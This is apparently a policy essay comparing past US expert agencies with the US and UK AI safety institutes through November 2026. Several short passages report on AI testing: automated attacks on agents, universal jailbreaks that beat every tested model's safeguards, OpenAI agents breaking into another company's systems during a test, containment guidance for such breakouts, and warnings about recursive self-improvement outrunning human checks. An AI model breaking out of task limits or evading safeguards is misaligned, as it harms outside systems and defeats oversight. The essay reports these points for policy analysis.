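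Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its full studies, which often took 18 months or more, were too slow for a Congress that lasts two years. They also argued that its work overlapped with that of other congressional agencies, and some Republicans thought it leaned towards the Democrats. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans resented its move into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Republican leaders had promised to cut government, and when the party took control of both chambers in January 1995, they wanted to begin with Congress itself.

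The complaint about speed was fair, and an office that could answer a question in six weeks might have had more supporters. The financial case against the office was weak, because it accounted for only about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. As for overlap, the Congressional Research Service mostly summarised existing knowledge, and the General Accounting Office mostly examined how federal programmes spent their money. Neither had a comparable team for long technical studies.

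Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, led an attempt to save the Office of Technology Assessment, and the House voted to keep a smaller version of it. But the final spending law provided only enough money to close it. The office stopped work on 29 September 1995, and its staff moved to universities, companies and other agencies. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so the office still exists in law, without money or staff.

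Because the statute survived, Congress needed only to appropriate money and appoint a board to revive the agency. Rush Holt, a physicist who represented New Jersey, repeatedly tried to persuade the House to do this. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for a restart, but the final law did not include the money. The same year, a review that Congress had requested from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing agencies instead.

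By then another agency had begun to revive the work. In 2002, at Congress's request, the General Accounting Office did a trial technology assessment on the use of biometrics at borders. The agency, which was renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, later made such assessments a regular service. In January 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team, which has since grown to more than a hundred people. The GAO published a framework for auditing AI systems in 2021.

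Congress therefore went seven years without any technology assessments of its own and more than twenty without a team of comparable size. It still needed advice after the office closed, but most of the office's expertise was lost, and the GAO had to build a new staff. Only the old staff's reports remain. They are still free to read online, but they would help a historian of missile defence more than a legislator with a question about a new technology.

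### The Bureau of Standards and the battery additive

The National Bureau of Standards, founded in 1901, became NIST in 1988. In the late 1940s, a California businessman named Jess Ritchie began selling AD-X2, a powder he said would revive worn-out car batteries. The bureau had tested battery additives for decades and had never found one that worked. It tested AD-X2 and found that it did not work either. Ritchie complained that the bureau's staff had not used it properly, gathered testimonials from satisfied customers and took his case to members of Congress.

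Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and his party also controlled Congress. The new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, sided with Ritchie. He told a Senate committee that the bureau's scientists "discount entirely the play of the marketplace", meaning that customers were better judges of the product. The Post Office had just ordered Ritchie to stop his mail-order business, citing fraud, but it suspended the order within days. In March, Weeks forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign.

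Several hundred of the bureau's staff reportedly threatened to leave, and scientific societies and newspapers defended Astin. In April, Weeks allowed him to stay temporarily and asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the tests. He restored Astin permanently in August. That autumn, the academy's committee reported that the bureau had done its work well and that AD-X2 had no value. Astin remained director until 1969.

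His reinstatement came before the committee reported, so the scientific evidence alone cannot explain it. The threat of resignations was probably important, because Weeks could replace one director far more easily than several hundred physicists and chemists. The bureau also had many outside supporters. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate four ...* (2012) similarly argues that an active network of supporters helps an agency resist closure. Its cases include OTA, which Congress closed, and the National Endowment for the Arts, which Congress tried and failed to close.

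The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research agency, fared worse under the same administration. Its forecasts of cotton prices had angered some members of Congress, and its survey of a community in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives. According to Lewis, Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and gave its work to two other agencies. Astin's victory is famous partly because experts who annoy a minister do not usually win.

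The bureau's staff could test the AD-X2 powder without the consent of its maker, Ritchie, though he could dispute their methods. Today's institutes can similarly download and test an open-weight model without its developer's consent.

The bureau did lose a large part of its workforce in 1953, but for a different reason. After a separate review of the bureau's role, the government moved the bureau's weapons laboratories, with more than a thousand staff, to the army and navy. The bureau's capacity shrank, but the government kept the engineers and their equipment. This resembles the hypothetical case of a team that moves to another agency, and counting only the bureau's payroll would make the transfer look like a loss to the government.

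### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of aircraft, train, ship and pipeline accidents, and of some road crashes. It began work in 1967, when Congress created the Department of Transportation. Its air-crash investigators came from the Civil Aeronautics Board, an older agency that Congress closed in 1985, so their expertise outlasted their original agency.

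The board was initially attached to the new department, which also contained the regulators whose mistakes it might have to expose. Congress made it fully independent in 1975. It has about 400 staff and five members. The members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. It has strong powers to gather evidence, and its investigators may enter a crash site, take wreckage for testing and demand documents. Manufacturers and airlines help to establish the facts because they know the equipment best, but they take no part in the board's analysis of the cause. The board publishes its conclusions, but the law bars their use in lawsuits for damages, so the board does not decide who pays.

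The law requires the transportation secretary to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. The secretary may refuse a recommendation but must give reasons. By the board's own count, recipients have accepted more than four-fifths of its recommendations.

Regulators and Congress can take many years to act on the board's recommendations. In July 1996, a Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. That December, the board asked the aviation regulator to reduce the risk of vapour in fuel tanks catching fire, and the regulator issued its final rule in 2008. Change on the railways took even longer. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the board began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress made them compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing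 them in 2020. The investigators' expertise lasted throughout those fifty years, but passengers got the full benefit only once there was a rule.

Leadership is the board's weaker point. The law allows a president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, well before the end of his term. The board continued to investigate crashes, but its members now have less reason to expect a fixed term to protect them.

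### How the three bodies score

The dates in the table are one year after OTA's closure, one year after Astin's dismissal, and the year of Brown's.

| Test | OTA, 1996 | Bureau of Standards, 1954 | NTSB, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Kept: statute still in force | Kept | Kept |
| Mandate | On paper only | Mostly kept: weapons work moved elsewhere | Kept |
| Money | Lost | Partly kept: funds for weapons work gone | Kept |
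| Staff | Lost | Kept in the civilian laboratories | Kept |
| Leadership | Lost | Restored | Partly kept: one member dismissed |
| Access | Lost | Kept | Kept, with legal powers |
| Freedom to publish | Lost: old reports still public | Kept | Kept |
| Use | Mostly lost | Partly kept: Post Office suspended its fraud order | Partly kept: some advice ignored for decades |

OTA's closure counts against the idea that expertise survives because it provokes less opposition than rules do. OTA could not order companies to do anything and did not recommend policies, yet Congress closed it after 23 years. The NTSB can compel companies to hand over evidence and often blames them in public, and it has lasted more than twice as long.

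Apart from their powers, the two bodies also differ in how visible their work is to the public. Each serious crash reminds people why the NTSB exists, whereas few voters would have noticed a missing OTA report on health technology. An AI institute may have the same difficulty as OTA, because the public can't see the accidents it prevents.

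## The US institute from 2023 to 2026

The US institute remains open, unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed. But since January 2025 the Trump administration has renamed the institute twice, changed its leaders repeatedly, given related testing work to other agencies and, according to several news reports, told it to stop publishing its findings. Its history shows how much technical capacity a government can lose, or keep, while the organisation stays open.

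### The founding and the first year

The Commerce Department set up the institute in November 2023 to help carry out the duties that President Biden's executive order had given the department a month earlier, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had a leadership team and a written strategy. The department based the strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The staff's main task was to develop metrics and standards for testing AI.

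The institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Late that year, it and the UK institute published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In November 2024 it founded the national security taskforce that it still chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects, which include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. The founding members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which gave a small civilian institute a link to weapons expertise it could hardly have hired for itself. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

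### The first months under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left early the next month. The institute kept its old name for more than four months after losing the order that had given it its purpose.

The institute's work may have changed before its name did. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report that staff were told to prioritize reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated, and that their superiors encouraged them to work on "America First" projects, such as testing tools that would strengthen the country's global position in AI.

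### A new name and a new mission

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he justified the change by saying that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

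That complaint does not fit the institute well, because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. It better fits the reporting duty in Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he promised both to free innovators from standards and to hold their systems to national security standards.

The table compares the new mission with the old one, as the 2024 strategy and the taskforce's founding announcement described it.

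| Subject | Safety institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread safe practices | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Standards | Establish metrics and standards for testing | Write guidelines on security and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Risks to test | Nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological, cyber, critical infrastructure and conventional military | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
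| Foreign AI | Prevent adversaries from misusing American technology | Assess adversaries' systems, including for hidden backdoors and covert influence, and track who adopts them |
| Other agencies | Chair a taskforce with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments | Develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office |
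| Other countries | Write common rules with partners that uphold human rights, safety and trust | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards |

The lines on purpose and on other countries changed most, and those on testing least. Someone who measured in 2024 whether a model could help make a biological weapon could have done the same job in 2026. The new list doesn't mention nuclear and radiological risks, but it doesn't exclude them either, because the words "such as" mark its items as examples.

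Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that lawmakers still had to give the institute enough money and authority. His description has held up well for the testing work, but it omits the new task of opposing other countries' regulations, which has little to do with measuring what a model can do.

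### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. By NIST's count, over 25 of the plan's more than 90 recommendations name the agency. The plan's recommendations include tests for national security risks, which staff would keep up to date, guidelines to help other agencies run their own evaluations, and security standards for AI data centres. They also include research into whether leading Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, with the results published "as appropriate".

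The plan has no legal force, as IFP points out, but it gave the institute tasks from the sitting president, which it had lacked since January. The Trump administration renamed the institute and gave it new work, which made the administration something like a second founder and may have reduced the risk that agencies face after a change of party.

Staff did much of this work. In September 2025 they published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, reporting shortcomings and security risks. They also built software that improves attacks on AI agents by repeatedly varying them and keeping the most successful. In March 2026 NIST staff reported that this method had found strong attacks against leading models, and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones. They argued that ordinary security tests often overestimate how well a model would resist an attacker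 who adapts. The institute also issued draft guidelines on automated evaluations, and received about 400 responses when it asked for advice on securing agents.

### How much money the institute has

Published figures for the institute's budget range from $10 million to $15 million because they count different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026). The institute also had a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two fiscal years. IFP gets $15 million by adding half of that loan to the appropriation. A third figure, $11 million, is the base in the president's budget request for 2027, which would add $16 million to it.

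The lower figure better reflects the institute's regular income, because the loan was temporary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, also uses the lower figure and puts the budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for outside contracts or the computing power to run tests. IFP thinks the institute would need at least $26 million to contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan. With that budget, it would run basic tests but leave out many of the plan's secondary tasks.

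### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Accounts differ on whether Burns ever started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says he was still in the hiring process when the department selected Fall. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cites reports that officials pushed him out after four days in the job.

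The department said publicly only that it had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post gave a more specific explanation, repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk". But the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model that month.

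If the Post's account is right, the White House removed Burns because of where he had worked, not because of anything he had found. That is less alarming than dismissing a director over a test result, as happened to Allen Astin at the Bureau of Standards. But it still narrows the choice of future directors, since few people have worked on the most advanced models without working for one of the companies that build them.

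The institute's access to models grew soon after Fall joined. In early May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The institute had lost a director over the dispute with Anthropic, but it kept its agreement with the company.

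Fall resigned in July after about three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration had not given a reason.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November. Raman is a former dean of engineering, so the institute has a technically trained leader. But he also has to run NIST, and an acting head has less standing than a permanent one to argue with a minister or recruit senior researchers.

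### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process to measure AI models' cyber abilities. The three agencies decide how capable a model must be before the process covers it, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd summarises this division of work (Budd 2026). The order also provides for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to models the process covers.

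The administration said it aimed to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. It had good reasons to involve the NSA, which has far more experience of such attacks than a small civilian institute and can use classified information. The Treasury's role stems partly from the alarm about banks that followed the announcement of Claude Mythos. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took his concerns about the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who was receptive.

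CISA was a less obvious choice. The Brennan Center, a legal research organization, describes the agency as "in tatters". It says the administration has removed a third of the agency's workforce and almost every senior career official. The order therefore gave a large testing job to an agency that was losing expertise. The US institute, which had already built tests and signed agreements with developers, was not one of the three in charge.

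Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some people inside the administration thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The overlap was only partial, because the new process was classified and covered cyber abilities, while CAISI led unclassified evaluations that also covered biology and chemistry. But cyber tests were among CAISI's most prominent work, and the order left it without a leading role in the government's main response to Mythos.

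### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal also reported, on 9 June, that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director. The paper's sources expected the institute to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

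According to the Journal, the instruction came as concern grew that people could use advanced models to carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. Secrecy has some value, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker choose a model or copy its methods. But an institute can publish a score and leave out the dangerous details, as the UK institute does. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause directly and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

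In his letter of 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued for publication mostly on commercial grounds. He said the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings helped private researchers build better tests. As a Republican senator, Budd could make this argument to a Republican White House without criticising its AI policy.

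The Associated Press says Congress asked about the missing reports in August, but Budd had already asked in June. The August date may refer to a later inquiry by other members.

### What the institute went on producing

Some results still came out during the pause. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, and the institute had published an assessment of it by the time Fall resigned. Results also became public from the institute's joint test with the UK institute of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. The Associated Press's statement in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" may be accurate for the autumn, but not for the whole period since June.

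Both models are Chinese, and the findings put both behind the best American models. The simplest explanation is that the instruction left room for reports on Chinese models, which the Action Plan requests, but officials may instead have approved each report separately. Either way, a government that publishes only its tests of foreign models can describe each one accurately and still give a misleading picture of the risks from AI as a whole.

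In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of concerns about their offensive cyber abilities, and lifted them two to three weeks later. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that, according to Anthropic, the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government used its own testers in a decision that affected a leading AI company, but the public account of their findings came from the company whose product they had tested rather than from the government.

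In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the institute. The questions cover knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered about half correctly, and that the best scored about 67%. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, but they did not. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

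DualChem is good evidence that technical work can survive political change. The institute and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, and the project continued through both renamings of the institute and all its changes of director. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale ran the reported tests and announced the results. The project is therefore better evidence that the institute can keep a partner than that it is free to publish.

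The institute also wrote guidance that month with the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies given the new testing role in June. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break through the limits on a task during training or testing. According to Executive Gov, a news site about the federal government, the steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The practices draw on older NIST guidance on cyber incidents and the institute's own experience of testing frontier models securely.

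This guidance carried out an Action Plan recommendation and addressed an urgent problem, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test in July. It also shows that the June order had not cut the institute off from the agencies that the order favoured. But guidance is easier to publish than test results, because it does not embarrass any particular company.

### The second renaming and the move to the White House

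On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allowed. The order's stated reason, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, was that the old term no longer reflected what the technology could do. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

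This renaming changed much less than the first. NIST's current description of the institute's mission lists the same six tasks in the same order as Lutnick's 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference in the list is that it no longer names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and refers only to NIST's staff and organisations in general.

Trump's other appointments that autumn could matter more. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders, listed in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said that nobody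 yet knew whether his role would include writing safety standards or reviewing models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Both tasks overlap with the institute's work.

Eight days later the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, according to an account of the story by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier, which would have been around April, to help manage the institute. That would explain why Budd addressed his June letter to them and sent Lutnick only a copy.

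A White House official explained the move by saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages.

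Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. One of the two men who would supervise the transferred officials reportedly helped to order the publication pause, which gives this fear some basis. The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the transport department, which guards against this sort of conflict.

Other people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A tester who works near the president's advisers can correct a mistake before it becomes policy, while a report from a small NIST office may never reach those advisers. The White House also prepares the president's budget request, so officials who find the institute useful could ask Congress for more money for it.

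Events since April give the optimistic reading only limited support. If Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to manage the institute, their involvement coincided with new testing agreements, but also with the publication pause and an order that gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies. In July the White House listed the Commerce Department, but not the institute, as a participant in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of security flaws. Closeness to the White House had not yet brought the institute much prominence. The coordination problems may be to blame, as the White House official suggested, and if so, a formal move could help. The 2028 budget request will be a better test of the optimistic reading than officials' statements so far.

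### The score in November 2026

| Test | US institute, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal existence | Kept, by decision of the executive branch |
| Mandate | Mostly kept: three other agencies lead the classified cyber tests |
| Money | Not met: $10m appropriated, for tasks that IFP costs at $84m |
| Staff | Partly kept: technical work continues after departures, but numbers are unconfirmed |
| Leadership | Weak: no permanent director since July |
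| Access | Kept: voluntary agreements with five named developers |
| Freedom to publish | Mostly lost: guidance and some tests of Chinese models appeared after June |
| Use | Partly kept: other agencies work with it, but it was left out of Gold Eagle |

The institute has kept more than the Office of Technology Assessment had a year after closing, especially in staff and access. It is weakest in money, leadership and freedom to publish. Money was already short before the troubles of 2026, so the shortage reflects years of modest funding more than any attempt to weaken the institute.

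Nobody has shown that Burns or Fall lost the director's post over an unwelcome finding, and Burns had little time to make one. But a future director would know that officials replaced Burns within days and were not forced to reverse the decision. Astin got his job back after his staff and outside scientists defended him, but the AI institute is far smaller than Astin's agency, and its staff had only just met their new director.

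The executive branch was able to rename the institute, rewrite its mission, replace its director, halt its reports and move its senior staff without a vote in Congress, which is why some members of Congress want to give it a basis in law. The same flexibility helped the institute in 2025, when Lutnick could adapt it to a new president's priorities without asking anyone to defend a body Biden had created.

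When the institute loses expertise, the government also doesn't always lose it. Weapons engineers who left the Bureau of Standards, for example, went to the army and navy. The NSA's testers may now know more about AI and cyber attacks than the institute ever did, and three officials in the White House would still be experts. American technical capacity could therefore be growing while the country's best-known institute weakens. Outsiders can't easily check, because the NSA's new tests are classified and its director decides who sees the results.

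## The UK institute from 2023 to 2026

Most of the US institute's setbacks came from decisions that officials could take without a vote in Congress. The UK institute has no more legal protection than the US one, because neither was created by statute. Yet three prime ministers from two parties have supported it, and by November 2026 it had far more money than the US institute and was freer to publish.

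### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The idea had support outside his party. *New National Purpose*, published by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, called for the taskforce to report directly to the prime minister.

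The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, he announced the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce became the institute, so it opened with money and staff already in place.

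The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out the institute's mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. At the launch, the government said the institute would look at risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI altogether.

According to Eastern Eye, critics at the time thought the institute might slow innovation or duplicate work technology companies were already doing. American critics had similarly complained that the Office of Technology Assessment duplicated others' work. The duplication complaint was weak in the UK institute's case, because a developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result and cannot compare the model with its rivals' unreleased ones.

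### The change of party

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. The party's manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* pointed out that the government had still not introduced a bill.

Trump repealed a rule in the United States and kept the testers, but in the UK the testers started work first and the promised rule did not follow. The British case therefore can't show that expertise outlasts rules, but it suggests that a government may find it easier to keep a team of experts than to pass a law. It is also consistent with the institute having made ministers feel less urgency about legislating. In the LabourList article, a supporter of the manifesto promise blames competing priorities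 instead.

The institute's survival under Labour is weaker evidence of durability than it looks. By November 2026 it had lasted 29 months under a different party from the one that created it. In Carpenter and Lewis's data on American agencies, about 3.6 agencies ended per 100 agency-years. At that rate, 92% would survive 29 months. Even if the risk were 67% higher, as Lewis found after a change of party, about 87% would. The money and responsibilities the institute gained in that time are stronger evidence.

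### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to research, among other things, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

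The list still included cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the possibility that AI could undermine human control. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said staff were researching the last of these. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He may also have wanted to make cooperation with Washington easier, since Trump had returned to office less than four weeks earlier, but he did not give this as a reason.

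Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Taken literally, this was wrong, because the same announcement added a team and ruled out work on bias, a subject the government had named in 2023. It could have been nearly true if staff had done little work on bias, and Kyle spoke as if they were already avoiding it.

The institute's later publications mostly support him. Its work still included dangers that come from the models themselves, though a body with "security" in its name might have confined itself to criminals and hostile states. Ten days after the speech, the government told Parliament in a written statement that such dangers were possible and that the institute would be critical to addressing them (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's research agenda covered models that act autonomously, AI that manipulates people's opinions, and wider disruption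 to society, according to a summary published that May by the technology industry's trade body, techUK (2025).

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests and included work on whether models could copy themselves or automate AI research. The institute's experts also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

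Staff continued similar work in 2026. In April they published a study of why models sometimes act against their users' intentions. In June they released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It covers five languages and both speech and text. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. This is less ambitious than its earlier aim of sparing humanity surprises, but it requires much the same tests. The US institute's first renaming changed more than the UK's did, because it came with an instruction to oppose other countries' regulations.

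### A new prime minister and a new parent department

Ministers were already using the institute's findings when Starmer was in office. On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models were becoming able to do work that had once needed rare hacking skills. They cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model (Wiggin, *Government publishes open letter to businesses*).

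Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer in July. On 20 July he gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place in the cabinet. Narayan already knew the institute because his junior post under Starmer had covered it, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026).

Burnham then broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

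The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake and warned of confusion unless Burnham made each department's responsibilities clearer. It objected mainly to splitting digital and technology policy among three departments. The AI Security Institute moved as a whole and ended up closer to the prime minister. By Lewis's definition it is still the same agency, because it has kept its main functions despite changes to its name and place in government.

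The move also put the institute in the same part of government as an AI Taskforce with a different aim. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced the taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, to increase the use of AI in public services and the economy. Its officials might prefer reassuring test results, though there is no public sign that the taskforce has interfered with the institute's findings.

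Jade Leung, who had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, stopped working full-time for the institute in September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said that she was stepping back for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The institute still had her advice, but it no longer had a senior technical manager who also worked for the prime minister every day.

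### The October money

Accounts in The Straits Times and Professional Security do not say how many years the £120 million that the chancellor, John Healey, announced on 24 October is meant to cover. For an institute that had £66 million a year, the answer makes a large difference:

| If the £120m covers | Extra per year | Total per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120m | £186m | 182% |
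| Three years | £40m | £106m | 61% |
| Five years | £24m | £90m | 36% |

These figures assume that the £66 million continues. Even the smallest increase would add more than twice the US institute's annual budget.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented spending on AI security as a way to give investors the confidence to build in the UK. Industry accepted that argument. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reported that the trade body had asked for more money for the institute, and described it as a source of technical expertise and international influence.

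Healey also funded new bodies whose work is close to the institute's, including a £100 million laboratory for AI and biological threats and a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. In the United States, the White House gave new cyber tests to other agencies while the US institute was short of money. The UK institute has less reason to see the new bodies as replacements, because it received more money in the same Budget, but all of them will want to hire similar people.

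### The directors' letter

In a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote mainly about recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system develops a more capable system, which then develops the next one, without people doing the work. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

The directors based this on the institute's three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to a summary by the business news site Inc. Russia (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth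 at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed entirely without people.

The directors argued that partial automation is already risky. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. The directors also warned that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

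They were also concerned about secrecy. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. This is a problem for an institute whose best-known work is testing models just before release, because by then a model may already have helped build its successor.

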